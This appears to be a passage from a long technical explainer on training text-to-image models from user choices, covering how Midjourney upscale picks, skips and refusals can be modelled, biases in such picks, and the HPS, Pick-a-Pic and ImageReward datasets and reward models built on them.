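If raters at Midjourney's rating parties skip the way this model's users tie, the same formula shows roughly how discarding the skips would distort the results. For a true gap of 1, fitting the ordinary pair model to the remaining votes would give an estimate of 1.19, because the close calls are missing. Counting each skip as half a win for both images gives a closer estimate of 0.96. But a skip is less clear than a tie, since some raters will skip when they don't understand the prompt or don't want to look at either picture for long.

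Users can also press more than one U button under the same grid. If the garden user upscales x1 and then x2, both have beaten x3 and x4, which settles four of the six pairs. What the presses imply about x1 against x2 depends on how the engineer reads them:

- If the order matters, Plackett's model applies. The user picked x1 from four images and then x2 from the remaining three, so x1 ranks higher.
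- If the order is an accident, for instance because she works from left to right, the engineer can add up the probabilities of the two orders and leave the pair open.
- If each press counts as a fresh pick from all four images, the first yields x1 over x2 and the second yields x2 over x1. The two labels pull the rewards together, much as a tie does.

The first reading requires the strongest assumptions, and a service could test it by checking whether the image users upscale first is also the one they later download or edit.

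After each choice, the Pick-a-Pic application replaces the rejected image and keeps the winner, so an image that stays for ten rounds appears in ten comparisons for one prompt. Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons with the same prompt, so that a few prompts would not dominate the training. The same weighting would suit a service whose users press several buttons per grid.

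### Grids with no pick

Sometimes the user picks nothing. The Luce rule can't represent this outcome without modification, because the probabilities it assigns to the K images add up to one. But dropping these grids discards information about the grid's overall quality that the picks can't replace. Suppose a second garden grid has rewards of −1, −1.5, −2 and −2.5, each two points below its counterpart in the first. The differences between the rewards are the same, so the pick probabilities are still 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, and no number of picks would show that the second grid is worse.

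The remedy is to add "none of these" to the choice set as an outside option, x0, with its own reward r0. Economists do the same with shoppers who leave without buying. The probability of no pick is then

P(none) = exp(r0) / [ exp(r0) + exp(r(x1)) + … + exp(r(xK)) ]

With r0 at zero, 14 per cent of users choose nothing from the first grid and 55 per cent choose nothing from the second. These rates show the difference in quality that the picks concealed. The outside option also gives rewards a fixed reference point, since users would accept an image with a reward of zero half the time if it were shown alone. Without that option, one could add ten points to every image for a single prompt without changing the likelihood of any pick. The fixed reference point lets a developer compare prompts and find, for instance, that the model draws gardens acceptably and hands badly.

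This measures absolute quality only in a limited sense, because r0 reflects how attractive it is to do something else. A new user with 25 free jobs has more reason to settle for a mediocre image than a subscriber who can rerun the prompt freely, so the subscriber will refuse the same grid more often. The price of a pick also matters, so refusals might fall between versions because upscales got cheaper, not because the pictures got better. An engineer can let r0 vary with the plan and the version, but needs enough data to estimate each value.

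A missing pick is also ambiguous, because a user who neither picks an image nor reruns the prompt may just have been called away. If a fifth of all users left the first grid for reasons unrelated to the images, the refusal rate would rise from 14 to 31 per cent, and an engineer who treated every departure as a rejection would estimate r0 at about 1 instead of zero. Every image would then seem about one point worse than it is, relative to choosing none. Counting only reruns as "none of these" would avoid most of that error, but would miss users who disliked the grid so much that they gave up.

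Near-duplicates also distort the outside option. Under the Luce rule, each extra image makes refusal less likely. If every image has a reward of zero and r0 is also zero, one in five users refuses a grid of four and one in 25 refuses a Draft grid of 24. But if the 24 drafts all show the same dull view of the garden, a user who dislikes one will dislike them all and refuse the grid about as often as she would have refused a single image. An engineer who relied on the rule would conclude that the drafts were much worse than they are.

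## What a selection shows about preference

Under the Luce rule, every pick is evidence about an image's reward, and Fan's argument likewise begins with a user who upscales an image because she prefers it. She nearly always does prefer it in the narrow sense that she pressed that button and not another. But engineers want to use her pick to predict what other people will want from other prompts, so her reason for pressing it matters.

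### Reasons for picking an image

A user may pick an image because she likes it, because it fits her prompt, because it suits a particular task, or because it would make a good starting point for edits. In the garden grid, x1 might have the best light, and x2 might be the only image with the tool shed. x3 might have a broad patch of plain sky, and x4 might have the best composition but one badly drawn hand, which the user could easily repaint. A sensible user could pick any of the four, and the labels would have the same form whatever the reason.

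A designer making a poster for the garden's open day needs room for a caption, so she picks x3, although she finds x1 prettier. Her prompt doesn't mention a caption, so a reward model trained on her pick can only score the empty sky higher. Suppose one user in ten needs caption space and always picks the emptier of two equally attractive images, while everyone else splits evenly. The emptier image then wins 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2. With the KL penalty and β at 0.1, training on that reward multiplies the odds of the emptier composition by about seven, including for the nine users in ten who don't need caption space.

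A pick made with edits in mind can be more directly misleading. If the user takes x4 and repaints the hand, her pick ranks an image with a bad hand above three with better ones. The U and V buttons don't reliably separate these cases, because the U buttons have also led to editing tools since version 5. Her later actions are more helpful, because a service that kept both versions of x4 could pair them, with the repainted image ranked above the original and the hand as the main difference.

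Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied prompts and upscales on Midjourney's Discord server in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*. They note that a user may upscale an image because it is so bad that it is funny, or to record how a picture came about. They expected such cases to have little effect overall, but did not count them. For example, a user who asks for a garden might get three competent pictures and one of a gardener watering his own head. If she upscales the gardener because he is funny, the labels rank that image above the other three. Her choice reflects a kind of liking, since she enjoyed the image, but few people who ask for a garden want more images like it.

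Some users upscale all four images in a grid. If each upscale counts as a preference for that image over the other three, the 12 resulting labels cancel out, as if the user had called the images equally good. But the user may well have a favourite and want all four files to show a client. Upscaling all four does suggest that the grid as a whole was acceptable.

A user who rewrites a prompt instead of picking an image may have no complaint about the images. One Midjourney user in the study asked for a logo with a walking tiger, then for the same logo on a white background, then for a running tiger, and finally for a tiger jumping with its mouth open. The first grid may have shown the tiger the user asked for, and the user may have wanted a different one only after seeing it. If an engineer counted that grid as a failure, the reward model would learn to give low scores to images that matched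 the prompt.

Research on image search offers an analogy. *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used eye-tracking records of 40 people doing 20 search tasks, who clicked only about 7 per cent of the relevant images they looked at. In the study, 96 per cent of the images they clicked were relevant, but so were 72 per cent of those they looked at and didn't click. A click was therefore good evidence of relevance, but not clicking was very weak evidence against it. Searchers often don't need to click, because the results page already shows them the picture. Midjourney users have been in a similar position since version 5, whose grids contain the images at full size.

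### Beauty and accuracy in one judgement

Even a user with no task in mind has to weigh several qualities against each other. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, studied this by asking people several questions about the same pair of images. Their raters were more than 40 AI researchers, who each judged about 30 pairs from openly available models. For each pair, a rater compared the images on six attributes:

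- beauty
- stray artefacts, such as sparkles or unfinished patches
- anatomy and the shape of objects
- the position and number of things in the scene
- style and colour
- the presence of the objects named in the prompt

The rater also gave an overall preference. It correlated strongly with beauty and every other attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that including the right objects may be relatively unimportant to people's preferences.

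The correlations have other possible explanations, so they don't show how much each attribute contributes to a preference. If both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, the presence of those objects could rarely decide a preference, however much people cared about it. The raters also hadn't written the prompts, and the woman who asked for a tool shed is more likely than a stranger to mind if it's missing. The same person also gave all seven ratings, so liking an image overall may have raised its scores for anatomy and style. The raters' profession is less of a worry, since their answers on a subset of pairs correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those of college students.

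A single label shows only that x1 beat x2, so an engineer can't tell whether x1 won because of its light or its shed. A reward model can learn from many labels how much weight users give each quality on average, but if users usually choose the more beautiful image, the model will give a high reward to a lovely garden with no shed. Users also upscale images because they are useful or because they want to edit them. This study could not measure those reasons because its raters did not use the images afterwards.

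### Position, small previews and tiredness

A user's choice can also depend on an image's position in the grid. No measurement of this effect for Midjourney's two-by-two grid seems to be public, so the evidence comes from other tasks and applies only by analogy.

The closest evidence on whether an image's position affects people's choices comes from astronomy. For *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) paid 30 people in Baltimore to choose which of several telescope images most resembled a reference image. Reviewers saw six candidates in one phase and three in the next, in random order. They favoured images near the start of a row, especially when the candidates were very alike. White and Peek suspect that this happens when a reviewer thinks no candidate is better than another. A Midjourney user choosing among four close variations of one picture might face the same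 difficulty. But these reviewers were judging similarity, not beauty, and each row began with a copy of the reference image, so they may have favoured whatever was next to it.

Eye-tracking studies disagree about where people look, apparently because the layouts differ. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) reviews earlier work in which attention concentrated at the top left of regular grids but in the middle of irregular image-search pages. On one such irregular page, people looked at the seventh image for an average of 0.69 seconds and at the fifth, at the end of a row, for 0.51 seconds (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2019, *Grid-based Evaluation Metrics for Web Image Search*). A two-by-two grid has no middle column and fits on one screen, so any effect of position is probably smaller there. If there is one, the top left image seems most likely to benefit.

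The size of the effect varies with the judge as well. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of 5.1 per cent in how often human annotators preferred a written answer depending on its position, and calls this relatively small. AI judges can be much more biased. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the first image it received in 44.8 per cent of calls, when an even spread would have given 27.8 per cent. It changed its choice on 54 per cent of prompts when the order changed. A service that replaced its users' picks with such a model's would probably add position bias.

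Position bias does limited harm if images are assigned to the grid's slots at random. Midjourney generates its four images from different noise, so there is no obvious reason for better images to appear more often in one slot. Suppose a fifth of users always press U1, and the rest follow the Luce rule with the rewards used earlier, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Each image is equally likely to be in the first slot, so over many grids the habitual U1 presses add the same amount to each image's share. The best image then wins about 3.2 times as often as the worst, instead of 4.5 times, and the apparent gap in reward shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.15. The reward model still ranks the images correctly but underestimates the differences between them.

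Midjourney could detect such a habit by counting presses, since U1 would get 40 per cent of them instead of 25. It could then add a constant for each slot to the rewards in the Luce rule, fit the constants along with the reward model, and drop them afterwards. Ready-made corrections from web search may not work as well, because they usually assume that position affects only whether a person looks at an item. Kang and colleagues found that this assumption fails on film-selection pages like those of Netflix, where position also affected how often people clicked on films they had looked at.

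Small previews hide differences that a user might care about. The astronomy project's images were 224 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the 256-pixel previews of Midjourney's first three versions. In the phase with three candidates, one was sometimes an exact copy of the reference image, and reviewers missed it about one time in nine even when it had the same orientation. The test was hard because the candidates were similar by design, but variations on one garden are similar too. The early upscaler also added detail after the user had chosen, so an engineer who uses those old picks should attach the label to the preview rather than the upscaled image.

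The same project shows how hard it is to measure tiredness. Its reviewers went through about 845,000 pages of images in 87 days, about 28,000 each, and spent seven to eight seconds per page when picking a single image. Their accuracy on questions with known answers fell from 96 per cent in the first phase to 91 and then 85, but the questions also became harder, so tiredness may not have contributed. Midjourney could look for tiredness more directly by checking whether the share of U1 presses rises late in long sessions.

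### How predictable upscales are

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether upscales follow any pattern. They collected 693,528 prompts and their images from one of the newcomers' channels on Midjourney's Discord server between 23 January and 1 March 2023. They removed prompts that contained reference images, were not in English, or had no usable text or output, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. Users had upscaled 25 per cent of these.

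Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict whether a prompt had led to an upscale. They gave ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, only the images, and GPT-2, an early language model, only the prompt. They tested both on equal numbers of upscaled and non-upscaled cases, so random guessing would be right half the time. They report an accuracy of 55.6 per cent from the images and 58.2 per cent from the prompts. They considered this too low for practical use, but enough to show that upscales are not random.

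The image classifier's results don't show that people choose among four images almost at random. The classifier predicted from a whole grid whether the user had upscaled any of its images, so it had to compare grids made by different users from different prompts. Some people upscale freely and others are saving their last free jobs, and the images contain little information about that. Within one grid, the user, the prompt and the occasion are the same for all four images, so these differences don't affect the comparison.

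The accuracy of the study's classifier does not measure how predictable a user's choice within a grid is. Suppose every grid has exactly one image with well-drawn hands, and users who upscale always choose it, but whether they upscale at all depends only on how many jobs they have left. A model could then predict every choice within a grid, yet the classifier would do no better than a coin toss. Conversely, if dragon enthusiasts upscaled an image from every grid but picked it at random, the classifier would do well on dragons even though their choices were unpredictable. To measure how predictable the choice is, a researcher would have to show a model all four images from grids where the user picked one, and test whether it identifies the pick more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

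The prompt classifier did better than the image classifier without access to any images. This result may reflect differences between users more than differences between images. Experienced users might write longer prompts and also upscale more often. If prompts from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, GPT-2 could also have learned to recognize the styles of people who upscale a lot.

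### Users adapt to the model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked for specific differences in wording. Prompts that led to an upscale averaged 16.7 words, against 14.8 for the others, and had longer sentences and more repeated words. They also contained more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which users add in the hope of a better picture. These made up 10.9 per cent of the words in upscaled prompts and 9.6 per cent in the rest. Upscaled prompts also had a lower perplexity, which means that GPT-2 assigned their wording a higher probability. All these differences were statistically significant but small.

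The researchers then grouped each user's successive attempts at one picture into a thread. Threads averaged 1.58 prompts, but 645 had at least ten. Over the first ten prompts of these long threads, the wording became more like that of the upscaled prompts. Prompts got longer, magic words and repetitions became more common, and perplexity fell. Midjourney's model wasn't learning from the users during a thread, so the users must have been adjusting to its output.

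The study offers two explanations and finds some support for both. Users may notice that they left out a detail and add it, which would explain the longer prompts and sentences. They may also pick up wording that the model handles well, which would explain the magic words, the repetitions and the lower perplexity. The researchers did not estimate how much each contributes.

The evidence that users adopt model-friendly wording is suggestive at best. The researchers counted a word as magic if it was at least a hundred times more common in the prompts than in ordinary text, and their list of 175 includes "dinosaur", "watercolor" and "poster". A user who adds "watercolor" is describing the picture she wants. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, as the researchers acknowledge. When they repeated the analysis on 1,045 long threads from Stable Diffusion users, most of the trends reappeared,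 but the steady rise in magic words did not.

They also found that prompts got longer in threads that began with short ones and shorter in threads that began with long ones, as if users were converging on a length that worked. Some of this would happen by chance, because they sorted the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and a thread that opens with an unusually short prompt is likely to end with a longer one.

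If users do adapt, their picks are risky training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a natural way to build a dataset from threads, which is to pair an upscaled image with one the user passed over and label both with the upscaled image's prompt. Say the garden user starts with "a community garden in spring", upscales nothing, adds "cinematic lighting, 8K", and upscales the result. The dataset would then mark the earlier image as the worse response to a prompt that included words the model hadn't received when it made that image. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to favour the effects that "cinematic lighting, 8K" has on the generator's images. The next generator would respond to those words even more strongly, and would serve people who write plainly less well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn of this kind of reinforcement but did not train a model to test it.

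Labels from a single grid avoid the mismatch, because all four images come from the same prompt. But the prompts still come from people who have learned how to prompt the current model, so a developer gets fewer labels for the prompts a newcomer would write for the same picture.

### Images and prompts that nobody judges

Adaptation is one cause of a wider selection bias. Users can only choose among images that the current model makes from the prompts they write. If a model can't spell, people soon stop asking for shop signs, so its developers collect few picks that depend on lettering and could wrongly conclude that users are satisfied with it. The picks also don't show whether users would prefer a kind of picture that the model never draws.

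Light users also contribute very little. In the Midjourney data, about a quarter of users wrote only one prompt, and together they supplied under 5 per cent of all prompts. Some may have left because they disliked the pictures, in which case the data contains the least about the people the service failed to please. Three-quarters of all prompts led to no upscale. If those include most of the requests that the model handles badly, a developer who trains only on picks will have the fewest labels where the model most needs to improve.

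Collecting preferences somewhere else changes the bias but does not remove it. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which presents a rival dataset built by hired annotators, prompts from Discord channels lean strongly towards certain styles. The Pick-a-Pic web application had many repeated prompts, and the 4.7 per cent of distinct prompts that appeared more than 50 times accounted for 34.9 per cent of its comparisons. Midjourney's rating parties widen the range of images but not of prompts, which still come from its own community.

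## Public datasets and the reward models built on them

Midjourney keeps its records of picks and votes private, so most of the evidence on how well a model can learn such choices comes from public datasets. In 2023, three research groups each described a dataset and a reward model trained on it. Wu and colleagues gathered choices that Stable Diffusion users had already made on Discord, and called their model Human Preference Score (HPS). Kirstain and colleagues collected choices through a free web application, Pick-a-Pic, and trained a model called PickScore on them. Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators instead for *ImageReward*.

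### Three ways to collect choices

The HPS dataset records 25,205 choices that 2,659 users made on Stable Foundation, the Stable Diffusion community's Discord server, in the seven weeks from 2 December 2022. No user made more than 267 choices. Users chose among images generated for their own prompts by sending one back to the bot to get a better version of it. Of the three datasets, this one is closest to Midjourney's incidental feedback, and it has the same weakness, since a user may have sent an image back because it needed the most work.

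Pick-a-Pic's users also wrote their own prompts, but the application asked them for a judgement. They arrived through social media, logged in with a Gmail or Discord account, and saw two images at a time. When they chose one or declared a tie, they got a new image. This puts Pick-a-Pic between incidental feedback and solicited ratings, because users came for their own reasons but had to answer a question to continue. By the time Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, 6,394 users had given 968,965 rankings, about 150 each. To keep out careless answers, the researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast and limited each user to 1,000 interactions, raising the limit from time to time. The two images could come from different models, or from one model with different guidance settings, so they often differed more than the images in a Midjourney grid.

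ImageReward's annotators judged images for prompts that other people had written, taken from DiffusionDB, a public collection drawn from the same Discord server that Wu and colleagues used. For each prompt, an annotator rated four to nine images on how well they matched the text, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and then ranked them. A written guide explained how to weigh these criteria when they conflicted, and inspectors checked the results. Over two months, the annotators ranked images for 8,878 prompts, and Xu and colleagues split the rankings into 136,892 pairs.

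| Dataset | Who chose | Images per choice | Whose prompts | Why they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | 2 to 4, nearly always 4 | Their own | To have the bot refine an image |
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of a web application | 2 | Their own | To answer the application and see another image |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 4 to 9, ranked | Other people's | As a job, by written criteria |

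The researchers disagreed about whether to trust the judgments of online users or hired workers. Xu and colleagues said that online users' clicks are noisy and follow no consistent standard. Kirstain and colleagues replied, in effect, that hired workers don't know what the prompt's author had in mind and have no goal of their own for the picture.

### Winners that return in the next round

Pick-a-Pic carries each winning image into the next round, a complication the other two datasets lack. Its training set contains 583,747 comparisons for 37,523 prompts, or nearly 16 per prompt. If the garden user keeps choosing x1, all the labels in its favour may reflect one feature she likes, such as the evening light.

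This does harm mainly because a user's taste persists from round to round. If every judgement depended only on the rewards of the two images and some fresh noise, earlier rounds would affect which pairs she sees, but each vote would still follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose instead that a series of images is equally popular with users in general, but each user has her own fixed order of preference among them. In the first round, each image wins half the time. The winner is the user's favourite of two, so it beats a third image two times out of three. An image that survives eight rounds is her favourite of nine, and it beats the tenth image nine times out of ten. An engineer who treated those ninth-round votes as independent would infer a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between images that the average user likes equally.

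Different users keep different images, so much of this error should cancel in a model trained on choices from thousands of people. It cancels less well when a few users supply many of the comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues' weighting by prompt doesn't correct the inflated win rate of a returning image.

The test set is cleaner because Kirstain and colleagues drew its 500 prompts from 500 different users and kept one comparison per prompt, so no test result depends on another. Many of these comparisons must still come from late rounds, in which one image had already beaten several others.

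### Consent and sexual content

Pick-a-Pic's users explicitly agreed to share their interactions in a public dataset, and Kirstain and colleagues replaced their identities with anonymous numbers. Wu and colleagues scraped users' messages for the HPS dataset without such an agreement. They sought no ethical review, on the grounds that anyone with an account could read the server. They anonymized the users and left out pictures that users had uploaded, which might have been private, but they acknowledge that the prompts may reveal sensitive information such as religious beliefs. They kept images of public figures to preserve the variety of the data, and marked them.

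Both groups tried to remove sexual and violent material. Wu and colleagues ran the Discord bot's detector on the images. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing forbidden phrases, filtered the collected prompts again, and banned users who generated such content. An image detector can catch a nude produced by an innocent prompt, which a phrase list would miss. Both groups warn that some of the material remains.

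If filtering removes all sexual images from a dataset, a reward model trained on it has no basis for scoring them and may score them high or low by accident. Xu and colleagues instead made harmlessness one of their annotators' criteria, which gives the model examples of harmful images that people ranked low. However, annotators applying this criterion may disagree with the prompt's author. Someone who asks for a gory battle scene may pick the goriest image, which an annotator might well rank last.

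### From a prompt and an image to a reward

HPS and PickScore are both modified versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns an image into a vector of the same length. During training, the networks learned to give an image and its own caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones, so the similarity of the two vectors measures how well a picture fits a description. Because this does not directly measure whether people like the picture, the researchers trained CLIP further on people's choices.

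PickScore's reward for an image x, given a prompt, is

r(x) = T · (text vector · image vector)

where the dot between the vectors is their inner product, and T is a scaling factor that the model learns. The HPS formula is nearly the same, with the factor fixed at 100. With a factor of 100, two garden images whose similarities to the prompt are 0.22 and 0.21 have rewards of 22 and 21. This gap of 1 means that the model expects users to choose the first image 73 per cent of the time, so further training has to move the vectors only slightly to change the model's predictions.

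To train PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues write the user's answer as two numbers, p1 and p2. These are 1 and 0 if she preferred x1, 0 and 1 if she preferred x2, and one half each for a tie. The model's predictions, q1 and q2, are the chances that the Luce choice rule gives the two images. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = p1 · (log p1 − log q1) + p2 · (log p2 − log q2)

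where a term with p equal to zero counts as zero. This is the KL divergence between the user's answer and the prediction. When she prefers x1, the loss reduces to −log q1, so making it small is the same as fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. If the model puts x1 ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when she agrees, 1.31 when she prefers x2, and 0.12 when she calls a tie.

Training took 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, less than one pass through the data, and finished in under an hour on eight GPUs. Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss in which the preferred image had to score higher than the images for other prompts in the same batch, hoping to preserve more of CLIP's general ability. This made the model worse at predicting users' choices, perhaps because learning to distinguish images made for different prompts doesn't help in choosing between two images made for the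 same prompt.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model trained on images and text. CLIP processes the prompt and the image separately and compares them only at the end, whereas ImageReward's text network has access to the image while processing the prompt. A small additional network then produces the reward. Xu and colleagues trained both BLIP and CLIP on their rankings, and BLIP was about two percentage points more accurate at predicting the annotators' preferences.

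### What the 2023 models could predict

Each group tested its model on choices it had held back from training. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The CLIP column shows how well the original model did without training on preferences.

| Model | Test set | Guessing | CLIP | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 5,000 Discord choices, mostly one of four | 26.1 | 32.9 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
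| PickScore | 500 Pick-a-Pic comparisons, with ties | 56.8 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| ImageReward | 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts | 50 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 65.1 |

The first row shows how predictable a user's choice within a set is, a measurement that was missing for Midjourney. The HPS model predicted the chosen image far more often than guessing would, so users' picks from a set of four follow a pattern that a model can learn, at least on the Stable Diffusion server.

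The figure for guessing in the second row looks too high for a choice between two images because the scoring rule gives half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, calls a tie. Tossing a coin between the two images would score 50 per cent on average. But Kirstain and colleagues let each method choose how readily to predict ties, and a method that called every pair a tie would score 56.8 per cent if users had called 68 of the 500 pairs ties, which is probably where the figure comes from. An older model that predicts beauty without considering the prompt also scored 56.8 per cent.

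Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, by which they mean that it beat friends and colleagues of theirs who had not written the prompts and didn't know what the prompt writers wanted. The same applies to the human participants in the HPS test. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points is also weak evidence that it is better than the people it was compared with, because with only 500 test comparisons, luck in drawing the sample can easily shift a score by two points.

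ImageReward's human agreement figure is how often two annotators agreed on a separate set of 778 pairs. The model's own score may be slightly inflated, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

None of these models is close to 100 per cent accurate, but no model could be if users' choices are partly random. A model that gave the four garden images in the earlier example their exact rewards would correctly predict the user's pick from all four 46 per cent of the time, and the vote between two of them drawn at random 69 per cent of the time. Those rewards were invented, but the example shows that 43.5 per cent on sets of four and 65 to 70 per cent on pairs may reflect about the same skill, and that both may be close to the highest accuracy possible.

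A model that often misjudges single choices can still be useful for averages over many choices. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 of their users' preferences to rank 45 combinations of image model and guidance setting. PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ranking, compared with 0.67 for HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. In another experiment, PickScore selected the best of 100 images for a prompt, and human judges preferred its selection to an unselected image 71 per cent of the time.

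These were large improvements on earlier measures. One standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs and ignores the prompts. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in FID between the images users chose and those they passed over. Kirstain and colleagues found that FID ranked nine model settings in almost the reverse of the order people preferred. They suspect the cause is strong guidance, which produces vivid images that people like but that look less like photographs.

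### Users and annotators teach different things

PickScore scored 70.5 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's test, and HPS, which also learned from users' own picks, came second with 66.7. ImageReward, which learned from annotators' rankings, scored 61.1, barely more than CLIP. These results suggest that annotators' rankings are a poor guide to what users choose, though Kirstain and colleagues point out that the models also differed in size, design and amount of data.

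A later comparison by Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, removes some of these differences. They trained the same, much larger model separately on the data from Pick-a-Pic and from ImageReward. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic got 70.6 per cent on the Pick-a-Pic test and 61.0 per cent on the ImageReward test. The version trained on ImageReward got 64.4 and 65.5. Each version did better than the other on the test from its own dataset, by 6.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and 4.5 on ImageReward. The datasets still differ in size and in the image models that produced the pictures, so the judges may not account for the whole gap. But a developer who wants to predict users' picks shouldn't assume that annotators' labels will work as well as users' own choices.

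In the same experiment, the larger model, when trained on Pick-a-Pic alone, did no better on that test than PickScore had two years earlier. This hints that PickScore was already near the limit of how well a model can predict these choices, since a stronger model should have scored higher if there were much more of a pattern to find.

### Successors built on vision-language models

The newer reward models start from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters. Unlike its predecessors, it gives each image a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, so that a doubtful label has less effect on training. This improved results slightly on every test, but the choice of starting model had a greater effect. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the same data, it scored 63.5 per cent on their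 new test set, HPDv3, while the Qwen model scored 76.9.

HPSv3's training data include choices by Midjourney users, which the 2023 models' data lacked. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 Midjourney images from Discord, where each prompt had four images and a record of which one the user selected. They call these selections "authentic user labels" and trained on 150,000 pairs made from them. Outsiders have thus done on a modest scale what Fan supposed Midjourney was doing itself. The experiment doesn't show how predictable Midjourney users' choices are, because all of these images went into the training set and none into the test set. Ma and colleagues also don't report results for a version trained without these images, so their claim that the data are crucial for handling user selections remains untested.

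Users' choices make up about a third of HPSv3's 1.5 million training pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic. Most of the rest come from annotators who had passed a test of their judgement. Between 9 and 19 of them compared the images in each new pair, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs for which confidence in the result exceeded 95 per cent. This selection makes the labels more reliable but excludes close calls, which are common when a user chooses among four images from one model.

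Later work has moved further away from users. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 pairs in which annotators compared images from a recent generator, Qwen-Image, once for beauty and once for faithfulness to the prompt. As in a Midjourney grid, both images in a pair come from the same generator. The model scores 86.7 per cent on the HPDv3 test. On new pairs like those it added, it scores 79.1 per cent for beauty and 88.1 per cent for faithfulness, but these two figures may be inflated. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, the researchers discarded labels when both HPSv3 and another AI judge disagreed with the annotator, which removed nearly a third of the pairs. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been sound judgements that are hard for such models to predict, and removing those makes the test easier.

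The same model scores 70.5 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's test, matching PickScore's result from 2023. HPSv3 scored slightly higher, at 72.8 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance with only 500 comparisons. Over three years, larger models and cleaner labels have greatly improved predictions of what panels of annotators agree on, but have done little or nothing to improve predictions of which image a user will choose for their own prompt.

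Preference training can also damage a model's ability to check an image against its prompt. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that HPS put less weight than CLIP on matching the text, and Kirstain and colleagues had noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a prettier image over a more faithful one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, measured the problem by showing each reward model one image with two captions, only one of which was correct. Because both captions came with the same image, its beauty could not favour either one. PickScore chose the correct caption 54.6 per cent of the time on a test where the captions describe the same things in different arrangements, and 50.6 per cent on a test of spatial positions. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both.

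HPSv3 did better on these two tests, with 66.9 and 85.9 per cent, but Su and colleagues report that the vision-language model it started from scored 83.4 and 97.0 without any preference training. The size of this loss is uncertain because they took the starting model to be Qwen2.5-VL, whereas Ma and colleagues say they used the older Qwen2-VL. Part of the gap may therefore only reflect the newer model's greater ability. However, when Su and colleagues trained another model on the ImageReward data, its understanding of images declined in the same way. Their explanation is that two images for one prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, so a model can predict most preferences from beauty alone and gets little training in recognising what the image shows.

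To fix this, Su and colleagues mix in training pairs that have the same image but different prompts, with the correct description as the winner. This improved the model's understanding of images without making it worse at predicting preferences. They needed no new human judgements for these pairs, because they could convert existing collections of questions about pictures. Users' picks from an image grid can't supply such pairs, since all the images in a grid have the same prompt.

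Other recent projects also get much of their training signal from sources besides users. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) makes its pairs by altering a prompt so that the resulting image has the wrong layout, and people then check the pairs. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) takes 50,000 pairs from the HPSv3 dataset and trains its model to imitate reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote about them. *RationalRewards* (2026) likewise trains a model to reason before it judges. It reports that on three tests of preference, its eight-billion-parameter model beats every open reward model that returns only a number.

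The 2023 reward models remain in use despite these weaknesses. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on faster image generation, uses PickScore and ImageReward to measure the quality of its images. Choices that Pick-a-Pic users made in 2023 can therefore still affect which image model researchers consider better, even though none of the images they compared came from today's generators.

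## How image models are trained on the labels

A reward model can only score images that already exist. To produce better pictures, a developer must either use the scores to choose among the generator's outputs, or use the scores or the labels behind them to change the generator itself. The methods differ mostly in how they use the rejected images.

### Reranking

The simplest method, called reranking, leaves the generator unchanged. The service makes many images for a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user only the best. In the garden grid, with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, showing only the top image raises the average reward from 0.25 to 1. The service discards the other images without training the generator on them, so the next prompt needs just as many.

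To test PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt from five fields of starting noise and 20 wordings of the prompt, some padded with phrases such as "award-winning, professional, highly detailed". Judges preferred PickScore's selection to an image made from the user's plain prompt 71 per cent of the time, and to a random image from the same set 82 per cent of the time. The padding therefore seems to have made the average image worse. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, ImageReward chose the top three of 9, 25 or 64 images, and its choices beat random ones 77 per cent of the time.

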